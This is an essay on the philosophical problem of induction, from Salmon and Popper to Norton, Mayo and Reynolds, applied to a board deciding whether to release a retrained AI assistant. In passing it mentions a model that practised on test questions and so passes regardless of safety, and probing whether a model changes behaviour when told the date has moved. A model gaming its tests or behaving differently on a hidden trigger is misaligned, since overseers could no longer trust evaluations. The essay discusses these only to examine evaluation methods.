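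Salmon therefore grants Popper that statements about corroboration have no predictive content, but he wants Popper to defend the directive to act on the best-corroborated theory. Since a directive can't be true, nobody can prove it, but they can *vindicate* it by showing that it suits the purpose for which people follow it. Salmon credits this way of putting the problem to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested it when Salmon presented the paper in 1980.

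Vindicating this directive would require explaining why it is better than a rival, such as "act on the worst-corroborated theory". The obvious explanation, that people who followed science have done better than people who ignored it, describes only past performance. Using it to recommend the directive for future decisions is inductive reasoning.

### Popper's realism

Salmon wondered why Popper found it so obvious that people should act on well-corroborated theories, and he found a possible explanation in Popper's autobiography. Popper was a realist, meaning he believed that the world exists independently of us. He wrote that a realist must believe in a cosmos rather than a chaos, and so in regularities, and that realists act on the theory that has best withstood tests because they have nothing nearer to the truth. Salmon conjectured that Popper was tacitly using a principle of the uniformity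 of nature, the assumption that Hume had found behind all inductive reasoning. If so, Popper was closer to the inductivists than he claimed.

*Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, a defence of Popper, replies that realism is only another conjecture, which people may keep as long as it withstands criticism. It adds that someone can believe the world contains regularities without believing that observations imply anything about the future. In the discussion below the article, Peter D. Jones answers that a Popperian who conjectures that past regularities will continue can then deduce everything an inductivist wants. Alan Forrester objects that this conjecture is false, because many regularities people noticed in the past have not continued.

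Forrester's objection resembles one that Salmon himself had made in *The Problem of Induction*. Nature is not uniform in every respect, so the strongest true uniformity principle is that *some* regularities persist, and that principle would not be enough to identify them. Salmon mentions that at every election someone finds a voting precinct that has always backed the winning presidential candidate. With so many precincts, we would expect this to happen by chance. We would be foolish to rely on that precinct at the next election, but we can be fairly confident that the next brick thrown at a window will break it.

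Suppose all five of the developer's versions so far have been safe. The training process may reliably produce safe assistants, or the developer may have been lucky. Knowing that the world contains regularities doesn't help to decide between these explanations. B could also be unsafe in an orderly world, since the latest kind of training may consistently lead to harmful answers. So even if Salmon was right about Popper's realism, that realism would not have given the developer a reason to prefer "A and B are safe". The developer needs a more specific principle that distinguishes the regularities worth projecting onto new cases from the others. Nelson Goodman had made the problem of finding such a principle famous as the "new riddle of induction".

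### A principle is needed, but is one available?

In *Salmon on rational prediction*, Forrester objects that nobody can justify a prediction in the way Salmon wants, because no procedure can make a theory more likely to be true. A reader of the article replies that Salmon was criticising Popper's solution, not offering his own. The reader is right about *Rational Prediction*. *Rational Prediction* concludes only that if it is rational to act on test results, some principle must connect those results with what has not yet happened. Someone who thinks no such principle can be justified can accept the whole argument and conclude that no prediction is rationally better than any other.

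Salmon says in *The Problem of Induction* that he is not claiming that Popper's method is incorrect, only that Popper faces the same task as the inductivists. "Act on the best-corroborated hypothesis" might be an excellent inductive principle. A developer could adopt it as company policy, but would have to defend it as a claim about what to expect and could no longer present it as a neutral summary of past tests. A developer who keeps A also needs an inductive principle, so Salmon's argument, like Hume's, favours neither choice.

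Watkins later tried to show, without using induction, that corroboration is a better guide than its rivals. According to *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989), part of his case is about success over the whole of human history, which is irrelevant because nobody has to act in the past. The part about the future, the paper argues, presupposes induction.

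## Whether a release can be rational without a prediction

Several philosophers sympathetic to Popper have tried to explain rational action without an inductive principle. If one of them had succeeded, a developer could defend a release without claiming that past results are a guide to later ones. We can test each attempt by turning it into a procedure for a release board choosing among three proposals: release B now, test B first, or keep A.

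### Success over the whole of history

*How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction* (Watkins, 1995) looks back on a solution that Watkins published in the epilogue of *Science and Scepticism* (1984) and modified in *Analysis* (1988). The solution distinguishes theoretical scientists, who want the theory that best serves the aims of science, from practical decision-makers, who want the hypothesis that gives the best guidance. Watkins thought the best corroborated theory, if there is one, best serves the aims of science because it will be deeper and wider than its rivals and, for all the tests have shown, possibly true. The hypothesis that gives the best guidance is harder to identify.

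The paper mentions two hypotheses about mice. One is that all mice have long tails, and the other is that the males do and the females don't. Someone who had examined only males would have no evidence for choosing between them. A theoretical scientist could leave the question open until somebody examined a female. The release board has the same kind of choice between "A and B are safe" and "A is safe, B is not", but it can't leave the question open in the same way, because some assistant will be answering a million requests a day while it waits.

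For practical decisions, Watkins compared the policy of acting on the best corroborated hypothesis with a rival, "counter-corroboration", which is to act against it. He argued that evidence, used without induction, favours the claim that the first policy is more successful over all human history. In his view, the evidence favours this claim over two others: that the rival is more successful in the same period, and that the rival will be more successful in future. In *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction*, Bamford objects that the first comparison is irrelevant and that the second relies on hidden induction.

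An example shows why the first comparison doesn't help. Suppose a company makes 60 releases, and at each one either following the test results or doing the opposite turns out well, but not both. Following the results turns out well in 38 of the first 40 releases and in 2 of the last 20. Following them is therefore more successful overall, with 40 successes against 20 for doing the opposite. Yet from release 41 onward, the board would do much better by doing the opposite. To rule out this possibility, the board has to assume that the first 40 releases are a guide to the last 20.

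Worrall (1989), in *Why both Popper and Watkins fail to solve the problem of induction*, starts from people's firm judgements about which decisions are rational and responsible. Nearly everyone would call a board irresponsible if it released a version that had just failed its safety tests. Worrall asks what such judgements rest on if Hume was right.

By 1995 Watkins no longer claimed complete success, as his title indicates, though he still thought his answer to the theoretical question was viable. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, reports that Watkins, in a 1999 book, shared a misgiving of the philosopher Elie Zahar. Zahar thought that technology needs the notion of reliability, even though theoretical science can do without any judgement about how its laws will perform in future. Releasing an AI assistant clearly counts as technology in this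 sense.

As a release procedure, Watkins's policy works like Popper's advice. It rules out none of the three proposals until somebody tests B, and recommends release once B has passed a severe test.

### Criticising proposals

David Miller, a former student of Popper's, thinks this whole discussion rests on a mistake. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, Miller (2014) calls it a logical mistake to suppose that we act on the basis of scientific hypotheses, since that turns the choice of an action into the choice of a hypothesis. He thinks people should instead use scientific theories to criticise individual designs, recipes and proposals. In an earlier lecture, *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, Miller (2007) said that theories serve to eliminate courses of action, not to generate them. A board that followed him would ask everyone in the room what is wrong with releasing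 B, rather than ask the product manager for reasons to think the release will go well.

| Proposal | A criticism that could eliminate it | What the critic assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Release B now | B's extra training used conversations full of harmful answers, and such training makes models give more of them | B will respond to this training as earlier models did |
| Test B first | B practised on the test questions during training, so it would pass whether or not it is safe | B will repeat in the test what it learned in training |
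| Keep A | A recommends drug doses that doctors have since found to be dangerous | A will go on recommending those doses |

If only one proposal survives, the board should adopt it. If none does, someone has to think of new ones, and Miller says only trial and error then remains. The decision is difficult when several proposals survive.

Miller imagines someone with a headache choosing between aspirin, which has a good record, and mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tried. He admits that preferring the aspirin because it has worked before "looks horribly like an appeal to induction". His theory doesn't require the patient to reject the aspirin, or to reject the macaroons for being untested. Under the theory, a decision is more rational the more severely people have criticised all the alternatives, and he suspects that biochemistry would rule out the macaroons. On this view,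 the board can't reject B merely because it is new. It has to look for something wrong with releasing B, for example by testing it.

Next, Miller supposes that people have tried both treatments many times, and that aspirin worked in 99% of cases and macaroons in 2%. He finds it surprisingly hard to say why the patient should take the aspirin. A frequency entails nothing about a single case, so today's headache may be among the 2% that macaroons cure. Similarly, if A has failed on 1 request in 10,000, it doesn't follow that it will fail on about 100 of tomorrow's million.

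Miller tentatively compares the choice to buying insurance. A traveller who insures a suitcase against loss can plan as if it will arrive, since the insurer will pay if it doesn't. The opposite policy, which pays out if the suitcase arrives safely, is possible in principle but would cost far more because most suitcases do arrive. A prudent traveller buys the cheaper policy, and so plans on the outcome that has been more frequent. Miller had grave doubts about this explanation and asked his audience what was wrong with it. One likely fault is that the insurer charges less to cover a loss because it expects suitcases to keep arriving at the old rate, so the traveller avoids making an inductive inference only because the insurer has already made it. By 2014 Miller was calling decisions of these two kinds perhaps the most difficult question facing his position.

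Even when criticism eliminates a proposal, a difficulty remains, because every critic in the table assumes that something will continue as before. A defender of releasing B could reply that, from this month on, training on harmful answers will make models safer. Nothing observed so far refutes this. Miller would not ask the critic to justify the opposite assumption, since he thinks nobody can justify anything, but then the board has two unjustified conjectures and no reason yet to prefer the critic's.

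Popper did have a rule against replies like the defender's. As Frederick explains it, scientists may revise a theory to save it from refutation only if the revision also solves some further problem. The defender's revision only rescues the proposal, so the rule excludes it. The board can then ask what kind of rule this is. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, distinguishes the rules that define chess, such as how a bishop moves, from strategic rules for playing it well. People can adopt defining rules by agreement, but a strategic rule is good only if following it improves the chance of winning. If Popper's rule merely defines what counts as science, a company that wants to avoid harming its users has no obvious reason to follow it. If it is strategic advice, somebody has to defend the hypothesis that boards which follow it will release fewer harmful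 systems.

Schramm also disputes Miller's inference that if tests have refuted one theory and not another, we should not prefer the refuted one. Schramm replies that this follows only if the test reports are true, which nobody can establish for certain. Advice of the form "reject the claim that B is safe if the grader's report is true" would then be useless. A board could probably accept this uncertainty, because boards routinely act on uncertain reports. But it would be treating a well-checked report as good enough to act on, and Miller's theory doesn't explain when a report is good enough.

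### Does keeping A need a prediction?

Even the case for keeping A, which involves no change, depends on the assumption that A will go on as before. Without that assumption, A's record is only a list of old answers, and tomorrow A could fail on none of its million requests or on all of them.

Lester's *Falsificationism Redux Indeed* gives a reason for preferring tested theories in practical matters that doesn't rely on induction. Testing has at least refuted the theory that they are "universally dangerous", which nobody has done for an untested theory. Lester adds that the tested theory may still not be the safer of the two. The advantage is very small here. A's harmless answers refute the claim that all of A's answers are harmful, but the developer could refute the same claim about B in a few seconds by getting one harmless answer from it. The board also fears that B will give a harmful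 answer once in 1,000 requests instead of once in 10,000, not that it will always give one.

Miller recommends caution in practical affairs on the grounds that the best proposals are those whose unwanted consequences people can eliminate. This gives little reason to keep A rather than release B, because the two choices are about equally easy to undo. The developer can withdraw B and put A back, though this doesn't take back a harmful answer that a user has already read. And putting A back is a remedy only if A then behaves as it used to, an assumption we have dropped. A gradual release of B relies on the same assumption, because the developer returns to A if the trial goes badly.

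Miller also points out that people usually look for an action that is good enough, not for the best one. Someone whose headache has gone need not worry about whether an untried cure would have had fewer side effects. A board that keeps A because it is good enough, however, is judging answers that A has yet to give, not a result it already has. Keeping A would at least save the staff the work of installing B, but that would be just as much a reason to keep an assistant with a terrible record.

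Testing B first doesn't avoid the problem, because it means keeping A for a few more weeks to answer requests while the tests run.

Now suppose the board restores the assumption and expects A to produce 100 failures a day. It then knows more about A than about B, but this doesn't yet make A the better choice. B may produce 10 failures a day or 1,000, and an assumption about A alone doesn't help the board determine which. A cautious board might still prefer A because it has an expected failure rate for it. If the board supports that expectation with a general principle, such as that similar things behave similarly, the principle will also support a similar expectation about B to some extent, since B is A with one more month of training.

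### Reasonable belief without justification

Alan Musgrave, who also studied under Popper, thinks the board may reasonably believe that A will go on as before even though nobody can justify the claim. Musgrave, in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction*, finds two premises behind Hume's sceptical conclusion. He accepts the first, that induction is invalid, but rejects the second, that it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify.

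In *Responses*, a set of replies to his critics, Musgrave (2006) argues that a reason for believing something need not be a reason for what one believes. If people have tried hard to show that a view is false and have failed, that doesn't show that the view is true, but it is a reason to think it true for the time being. Musgrave's example is children who believe in Santa Claus because their parents told them about him. It is reasonable for them to believe this falsehood and to leave out his supper on Christmas Eve.

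He quotes the philosopher Volker Gadenne against Popperians who reject every kind of justification. Gadenne argues that on their view, believing any claim is as justified as believing its opposite, which is plain scepticism. Calling criticism rational doesn't help unless criticism makes some beliefs more acceptable than others with respect to truth. The same objection applies to a board run on Miller's lines, whose meetings are pointless if an hour of criticism never gives its members more reason to expect harm from one proposal than from another.

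Under Musgrave's procedure, the board compares hypotheses, believes the one that has best survived serious criticism, and acts on that belief. Before anyone has tested B, the board cannot reasonably believe either that B is safe or that it isn't, because neither hypothesis has survived serious criticism. To form a reasonable belief about B, the board must therefore order a test. If B passes a severe test, the board may believe that B is safe and release it. If B then does harm, the board's belief was false, but holding it was still reasonable.

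Mayo, whose account of severe tests differs from Popper's, asks what is so good about a theory that is, by historical accident, the best tested so far. Musgrave replies that being the best tested is what makes it good. This reply doesn't help us choose between two hypotheses that have passed the same tests, such as "A is safe" and "A is safe until tonight."

Musgrave discusses a view, which he once tentatively favoured, that could separate these two hypotheses. On this view, evidence supports a new theory only in comparison with the theory it is meant to replace, so results that both theories predict don't count in favour of the new one. Here the new theory is "A is safe until tonight", and A's record doesn't support it over the older hypothesis that A is safe. A sensible board wants this verdict, but it depends on the order in which people thought of the hypotheses. If the developer had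 begun with "A is safe until tonight", then "A is safe" would be the new theory without support. Musgrave grants that such dependence on history seems unacceptable. It is especially odd in a release decision, since A's behaviour tomorrow doesn't depend on which hypothesis someone wrote down first.

He also argues that critical rationalists can ignore hypotheses that nobody has thought of, because nobody can believe them. That is true of belief, but flaws that nobody has thought of, like the one that Morse code exposed, can still hurt people. A board may reasonably believe that B is safe and still want to allow for such flaws, but it can't do so if its only options are to believe or not believe.

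Schramm agrees that it is the act of believing that can be reasonable, and proposes that a belief should be firmer the harder people have tried to refute it. He compares this with software testing, in which programmers try as hard as they can to make a program fail, and trust it more when they can't. Degrees of belief suit the board better, since by the earlier arithmetic it had to be more than 91% sure that B was the good version before releasing B untested. However, someone who trusts a program more because it survived past tests expects it to do better in future than a program that didn't. Schramm accepts this, and concludes that Popper's followers must choose between Miller's version, which leaves the problem of induction unsolved, and a version like Musgrave's, which he considers a form of ordinary induction.

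Schramm also gives a reason why the board needs some beliefs. Scientists who followed all of Popper's rules because a fortune teller told them to would not be pursuing the truth rationally, even if the rules were the best anyone could have. Likewise, a board that followed an excellent release procedure for no reason would not be acting rationally. Schramm infers that rational action requires rational belief, in this case the belief that the procedure is a good one.

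### Permission to act against the tests

Frederick agrees that Popper slipped into induction, but he still rejects induction and instead gives up Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory.

Frederick argues that Popper contradicted himself. Popper's advice requires a rational person to act on the theory that has best survived criticism, but his account of science encourages people to try to refute that theory, which means attempting something impossible according to the theory. Frederick mentions Galileo, who built a telescope although Kepler's optical theory, the most advanced of the time, ruled one out, and Edison, whose electric light refuted the unanimous opinion of scientists. If such people acted rationally, then rationality does not always require us to act on the best-tested theory. Frederick concludes that we can rationally act either on the theory or against it, since it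 may be true or false. He thinks that philosophers who want theories they can rely on are asking for something nobody can have.

Popper could answer that the two pieces of advice suit different aims. An engineer who attacks B in a laboratory wants to find out whether B is safe and loses little if it isn't. A manager who releases B to the public wants it to behave. Popper could therefore consistently tell the engineer to attack the hypothesis that B is safe and the manager to act on it once it has survived those attacks. Edison is a better example for Frederick than a scientist running a test, because Edison wanted a lamp that worked. But we remember Edison because he succeeded, and the example leaves out everyone who defied the best theory of the day and failed.

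A release procedure built on Frederick's principle would never eliminate a proposal because of test results. The proposals to release B, to test B and to keep A would always remain open, and so would a proposal to release a version that had failed every test. Frederick discusses a stock example in this debate, a jump from a tenth-storey window, and remarks that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of free fall can choose many other ways of doing so. This is true, but his principle gives nobody a reason to choose another way over jumping.

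The board might appeal to a reason outside science, such as a duty not to harm its users, but to apply that duty it would need some view of which proposal would harm more people. Frederick holds that no test result makes it more rational to act on one such view than on another. His position is consistent, but a board that adopted it could defend any decision.

### A minimal inductive principle

In *Popper on demarcation and induction* (1974), the philosopher Imre Lakatos asked Karl Popper to accept a small amount of induction. Lakatos thought that Popper had described a game of science, with rules for proposing, testing and discarding theories, but had not explained why anyone who cares about truth should play it. To fill this gap, he wanted Popper to conjecture openly that theories that do well by these rules tend to be closer to the truth than those they replace. Lakatos did not claim that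 anyone could prove this.

Popper nearly agreed. In a note to his replies to critics, published the same year, he conceded that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his position. Lester calls the remark at worst a small slip, and reports that Miller thinks Popper was wrong to admit even that much. According to Miller, deductivists influenced by Lakatos rightly saw that past performance has no deductive bearing on future usefulness, but drifted back to induction because they still thought choosing an action meant choosing a hypothesis.

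But critics of a proposal need hypotheses about what would happen if the board adopted it, and Lakatos at least offers a reason for using well-tested ones. A board that followed Lakatos would write the principle into its release policy, where anybody could criticise it. It would compare the three proposals by what the best-tested hypotheses imply about each. It would reject a proposal to release a version that had failed its tests, and it could explain why.

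The principle may still be too weak for the board's purpose, because a theory can be close to the truth and still be unsafe to rely on. If B explained how to make a nerve agent only once, the theory "B never explains how to make a nerve agent" would be very close to the truth in the ordinary sense, but that one answer could matter more than all the others. Miller adds that Popper's definition of closeness to the truth failed, and that it remains unclear how evidence could show that one false theory is closer to the truth than another.

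The principle also does not settle the case in which nobody has tested B, because "A and B are safe" and "A is safe, B is not" are then equally well tested. To choose between them without testing B, the board would need a principle about which systems are similar enough for the results of one to count as evidence about another.

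## Which inductive principle would be enough

Even if Salmon was right and the release board is willing to adopt an inductive principle without proof, the board still has to choose one. A useful principle would support expecting an unchanged A to keep failing on about 1 request in 10,000, and would also support some expectation about B. Most of the principles that philosophers have proposed give more support to expectations about A than to expectations about B.

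### The uniformity of nature

The oldest candidate is the principle that observed regularities will continue. If it applies to every observed regularity, it contradicts itself. Suppose the developer's five versions, ending with A, failed on 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 requests in 10,000. The failure rate halved with each new version, so B should fail on 1 request in 20,000. But every version also failed on at least 1 request in 10,000, so by the same principle B should fail at least that often.

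Kant's principle, that every event follows from something earlier according to some rule, is weaker. As Salmon points out, it doesn't identify the rules either. If B turns out worse than A, the principle implies that something caused the decline, but the board wanted to know beforehand whether a month of training would make the system worse.

Norton describes more detailed principles that Russell proposed, including the "postulate of analogy". Suppose that whenever we can observe two kinds of event, we have reason to believe that one causes the other. The postulate says that when we see the cause but can't check for the effect, the effect has probably occurred too. The board could apply this if it had reason to believe that this kind of training produces safe assistants, but that claim is already a bridging premise. Norton adds that Russell's postulates contain so much physics that they probably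 reflect the science of his day and are unlikely to be lasting foundations.

The philosopher Max Black suggested that a rule's own record could increase our confidence in it. If the rule "expect the next case to be like most past cases" has usually worked, then by that rule it will work next time. Salmon replied with the opposite rule, "expect the next case to be unlike most past cases". It has usually failed, so by its own standard it will work next time. A board that released only versions that had failed their tests could use this argument to claim that its next release would go well because most earlier ones had gone badly. Black accepted that such arguments don't answer Hume, but he thought they could increase our confidence in a rule that we already had some reason to trust.

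### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can show that any induction will succeed. He argued that we should use induction anyway, because it will work if any method does. If a crystal gazer kept making correct predictions, for example, we could infer by induction that the success would continue. Reichenbach compared our position to that of someone fishing in an uncharted place, who may find no fish but can't catch any without casting a net. Norton calls this argument an act of desperation. Salmon thought it was incomplete but still the most promising approach available.

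Under Reichenbach's rule, if *m* of the *n* cases observed so far have some feature, we estimate that its long-run frequency is about *m*/*n*, and we correct the estimate as more cases come in. If the frequency settles towards a limit, the estimates will eventually come as close to that limit as we like. For A, 100 failures in a million requests give an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

Other rules also reach the limit. One such rule adds 1,000/*n* to every estimate, which would give 11 failures in 10,000 after a million requests but would make almost no difference after a billion. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was simpler (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Wesley Salmon*, 2018). Salmon objected that simplicity can settle the choice only between rules that are equivalent in practice, which these are not.

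Salmon tried to exclude the rivals with further requirements. One is that no frequency may be negative and the frequencies of all the outcomes must add up to one. This excludes the rule just described, which after 500 requests and no failures would estimate that 200% of answers are harmful. Another is that the estimate must not depend on the language people use to describe the evidence. This excludes a rule that adds one imaginary case to each category of answer. After 100 harmless answers, that rule puts the frequency of harmful ones at 1/102. If someone divides the harmless answers into "helpful" and "useless", the estimate changes to 1/103, although nothing about the assistant has changed.

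Ian Hacking showed that these requirements single out Reichenbach's rule only if we strengthen them and also assume that the order of the observations makes no difference. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. It would be a poor assumption about A if all 100 failures had occurred in the past week. Salmon conceded that for someone who takes probabilities from observed frequencies, exchangeability is an assumption about the facts, so we can't justify building it into a method meant to work before we know anything. He later proposed adopting it as a wager and testing it.

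The board's question about B is largely whether A's and B's answers are exchangeable, meaning that they can be treated as a single list whose order makes no difference. If they are, we can learn what to expect from B's first answer by looking at A's million. But this assumes that the change from A to B is irrelevant. If B's answers instead begin a new list, Reichenbach's argument guarantees only that we would eventually learn B's failure rate by watching B, with no limit on how long that would take.

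Salmon treated a similar choice as a problem about the *reference class*, the group of cases whose frequency we apply to a single new case. He recommended the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the largest one that no relevant feature divides into parts with different frequencies. "Answers by our assistants" is a broad class with plenty of data, but it is homogeneous only if the version makes no difference to the frequency. Salmon allowed for cases in which people suspect that a class is mixed but don't know how to divide it. Here, the developer knows how to divide the class into answers by A and answers by B, but not whether the two parts have different frequencies.

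### Green, grue and safe-so-far

Even with one agreed rule, the board has to decide which features to apply it to. Goodman showed this with emeralds. All emeralds examined so far are green. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. If we apply the rule to "green", we would expect an emerald first examined after midnight to be green, but if we apply it to "grue", we would expect that emerald to be blue.

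Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before midnight, green after) would have to mention a time to define "green". He preferred "green" because of its *entrenchment*, its long history of successful use in projections.

Suppose all five of the developer's versions have been safe. Call a version *safe-so-far* if it is safe and no later than A, or unsafe and later than A. All five versions are both safe and safe-so-far, but B comes after A, so it can't be both.

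"Safe-so-far" is less contrived than "grue". An emerald's colour depends on its chemistry, which doesn't change because a certain time arrives or somebody looks at it. "A is safe until tonight" resembles the grue hypothesis, because it predicts a change without a cause. But between A and B, a month of training changed the weights, and the weights affect every answer. "Our assistant was safe until we retrained it" describes an ordinary kind of software fault. Entrenchment doesn't clearly favour "safe" here either, since people have complained for decades that software worked until it was updated.

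A real causal difference is reason to take the pessimistic hypothesis seriously, but not enough to believe it, because the training may have made B safer. "Safe-so-far" is also still odd because it implies that every later version will be unsafe, whatever the developer does. A more sensible rival to "all our versions are safe" is that this kind of training raises the failure probability.

Reynolds finds the same problem in ordinary test scores. A model that does well on legal questions with the relevant texts supplied may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions when somebody has already found the texts. More questions of the same type won't distinguish these possibilities.

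### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian board would assign a probability to each hypothesis and revise it as evidence came in, giving more weight to hypotheses under which the evidence was more likely. It could at least say whether it was more than 91% sure that B was the good version, the threshold given earlier for releasing B untested. The method requires a *prior*, the probabilities the board assigns before seeing the evidence.

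The prior soon matters little for A. Two people who start with different opinions about A's failure probability will both put it close to 1 in 10,000 after seeing 100 failures in a million requests, provided that they treat the requests as exchangeable and neither ruled that value out in advance.

A's record is evidence about B only if the prior links their failure probabilities. Someone who treats the two probabilities as independent learns nothing about B from A's record, while someone certain that they are equal can apply the whole record to B. Most people would fall in between, expecting B's probability to be fairly close to A's but allowing some chance that the training changed it a lot.

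Testing A more thoroughly can't reduce this last doubt, even with another billion requests. The tests show what A is like, but they don't change the board's opinion about how far a month of training might have moved B from an A of that quality. To reduce the doubt, the board needs tests of B or evidence about modifications, such as how much earlier versions differed from their predecessors. Once the board has stated its prior, statisticians can quantify the remaining doubt.

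Updating doesn't solve Goodman's riddle either. If a board starts out thinking "all versions are safe" is ten times as probable as "all versions are safe-so-far", it will still think so after studying the record up to A, because both hypotheses predicted that record equally well. A more suspicious board could start with the opposite ratio, and the record wouldn't change that ratio either.

Appealing to probability doesn't solve Hume's problem either. Salmon poses a dilemma about the word "probable". If it means "true in most cases", we have an excellent reason to prefer probable conclusions, but we can't show that induction leads to them. If it means "reasonable to believe on the evidence", induction may lead to probable conclusions by definition, but we can't show that they are usually true. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* adds that the standard arguments for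 treating evidential support as a matter of probability are all circular. A board can still use Bayesian updating without having answered Hume. One practical advantage is that the board must write down its bridging premise, since the prior is incomplete without it.

### Norton: facts license inductions

The principles so far are meant to apply to any subject. Norton (2013), in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, argues that facts about the particular subject, rather than a universal rule, justify each induction. He calls this the *material theory*.

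Suppose one sample of pure gold melts at 1,064°C and one candle melts at 60°C. We can safely infer that other samples of pure gold will melt at the same temperature, but not that other candles will. The two inferences have the same form, but the one about gold is safe because of a fact about chemistry, which is that samples of a pure element normally share their melting point. Candles can differ because their makers use many different waxes.

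Two facts about computers support the expectation that A will keep its failure rate while the software and the users stay the same. Stored weights don't change by themselves, and the same program running on the same weights will treat similar requests similarly. If the company opens A to a new age group, these facts no longer support that expectation.

Whether A's results apply to B depends on what the developer changed. If the developer had changed only the typeface in the chat window, all of A's results about what the model writes would carry over, licensed by the fact that the model receives no information about the typeface. Nobody knows a comparable fact about a month of training, so under Norton's theory the board has no license to apply A's failure rate to B, however long A's record is.

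The theory also suggests what the developer could do. In an earlier paper, Norton says that we control the risk in an induction by learning more facts, which give us more premises and also more kinds of inference that we may draw locally. A developer with money for one more study might therefore learn more about B by investigating what this kind of training does to a model than by sending A another million requests.

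Critics object that we also learn local facts by induction, so each one requires further facts, and the regress returns. Norton replies that this objection assumes all knowledge forms a hierarchy built on experience, a picture he considers untenable. Whether or not he is right, a similar problem arises in practice. A developer who claims to know that training on mathematics never affects refusals must have learned this from earlier models, so someone has to ask whether B is like them.

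*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* reports Thomas Kelly's view that the natural place to challenge Norton is in cases where people seem to reason well without knowing any local facts. Suppose a developer has retrained 50 models, found all of them safe, and has no idea why. Expecting the next one to be safe seems reasonable. Norton would have to say either that the developer is unknowingly relying on some fact, perhaps that the 50 training runs were alike in the ways that matter, or that the expectation has no support. The paper defends Norton against a related criticism by Richard Dawid.

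### Mayo: would the test have found the flaw?

Mayo counts a pass as good evidence that a flaw is absent if the test would very probably have revealed the flaw had it been there. If B failed ten times as often as A, it would rarely pass the earlier test of 10,000 requests, so a pass by B is good evidence that it does not fail that often.

But if B fails only twice as often as A, it has about a 95% chance of passing, so the same pass is almost no evidence against this smaller deterioration. On Mayo's account, the developer must say which flaws a pass has ruled out.

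Applied to A, the principle supports claims about the flaws that A's tests could have found. Testers can also look for some flaws that would appear only in the future. For example, to check whether A will behave differently next year, they can tell it that it is already next year and see whether its answers change.

Under this principle, A's test results are no evidence that B is free of flaws introduced by the extra training. The tests ended before that training began, so their results would have been the same whatever the training did, and they could not have revealed such flaws.

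Knowledge about the tests may carry over to B. If a red team has found weaknesses in many earlier versions, the developer has some reason to think it would find similar ones in B. The developer can check by planting a known flaw in a copy of B and seeing whether the red team discovers it. This shows how well the team finds flaws the developer has thought of. The developer must again go beyond what anyone has observed to conclude that the team would find other flaws, or that it will do as well next month. Mayo's standard therefore works as an inductive principle about methods, and it requires the board to test B.

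### Reynolds: one extension at a time

Goodman called a description *projectible* if it is fit to carry over to new cases. Reynolds (July 2026) applies the idea more narrowly, to a single extension from one result to stated unobserved cases under stated conditions. In this usage, it makes no sense to ask whether a benchmark is projectible in general. The same score may be strong evidence of how a system will handle more questions of the same type but weak evidence of how it would handle a lawyer's daily work.

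Reynolds looks for four kinds of evidence: samples of the new cases, experiments that vary a suspect feature, background knowledge about which differences matter, and repetition on another system or in a later period. He then classifies each extension as supported, defeated or unresolved, and he opposes combining these verdicts into one score. He doesn't require entrenchment or claim to solve the problem of induction.

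To check whether one finding supports another, he writes a record for each with five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. For the board, the first record might describe system A, a random sample of September's requests, the usual safeguards, harmful answers flagged by the grader, and September. The second, for the release, would describe system B, all of October's requests, the same safeguards, harmful answers that reach users, and October. Four of the five fields differ, which is easy to miss if both systems are called "our assistant". Where fields differ, the inference needs a bridging premise supported by its own evidence.

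Sometimes the findings in an argument do not combine to support its conclusion. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in another program's drafts. Both findings could be true even if one in five final memos omits a decisive case, because neither study measured omissions.

Even when the records match, the combined inference can fail. Reynolds writes his point about chains of inference, mentioned at the start, as a *non-composition principle*:

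Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr means that an inference has enough evidence, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the first inference followed by the second. The combined inference could fail for our assistants. Suppose that in every 10,000 requests, A drafts 10 harmful answers and a filter stops 9 of them, while B drafts only 5. If the filter still stops 90%, B will fail on only 1 request in 20,000. But the training may have removed only obvious cases that the filter would have stopped anyway. Then the filter stops 4 of B's 5 harmful drafts, and B fails on 1 request in 10,000, as often as A. The 1-in-20,000 estimate is right only if the filter stops the same share of harmful drafts from both versions.

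His main case is a hypothetical study of an Ontario law firm that wants an AI program to draft research memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The firm tests the program on 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo needs. The firm repeats the test with irrelevant cases placed near the top of the search results. It will accept the program for either kind of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the checked memos have a serious defect, and if no checked memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

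| Use | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |
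| Any use with a later model or database | Not tested | Not tested | None | Unresolved |

The good result on termination clauses doesn't make up for the bad one on notice periods, though both belong to employment law. The study also doesn't confirm the developer's claim that its benchmark predicts legal work. The firm tested only one program, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and couldn't explain why some memos were defective. The local evidence replaces the benchmark for this decision. The last row is our case of version B, where results for the current program don't settle how a later one will perform, even if the product keeps its name.

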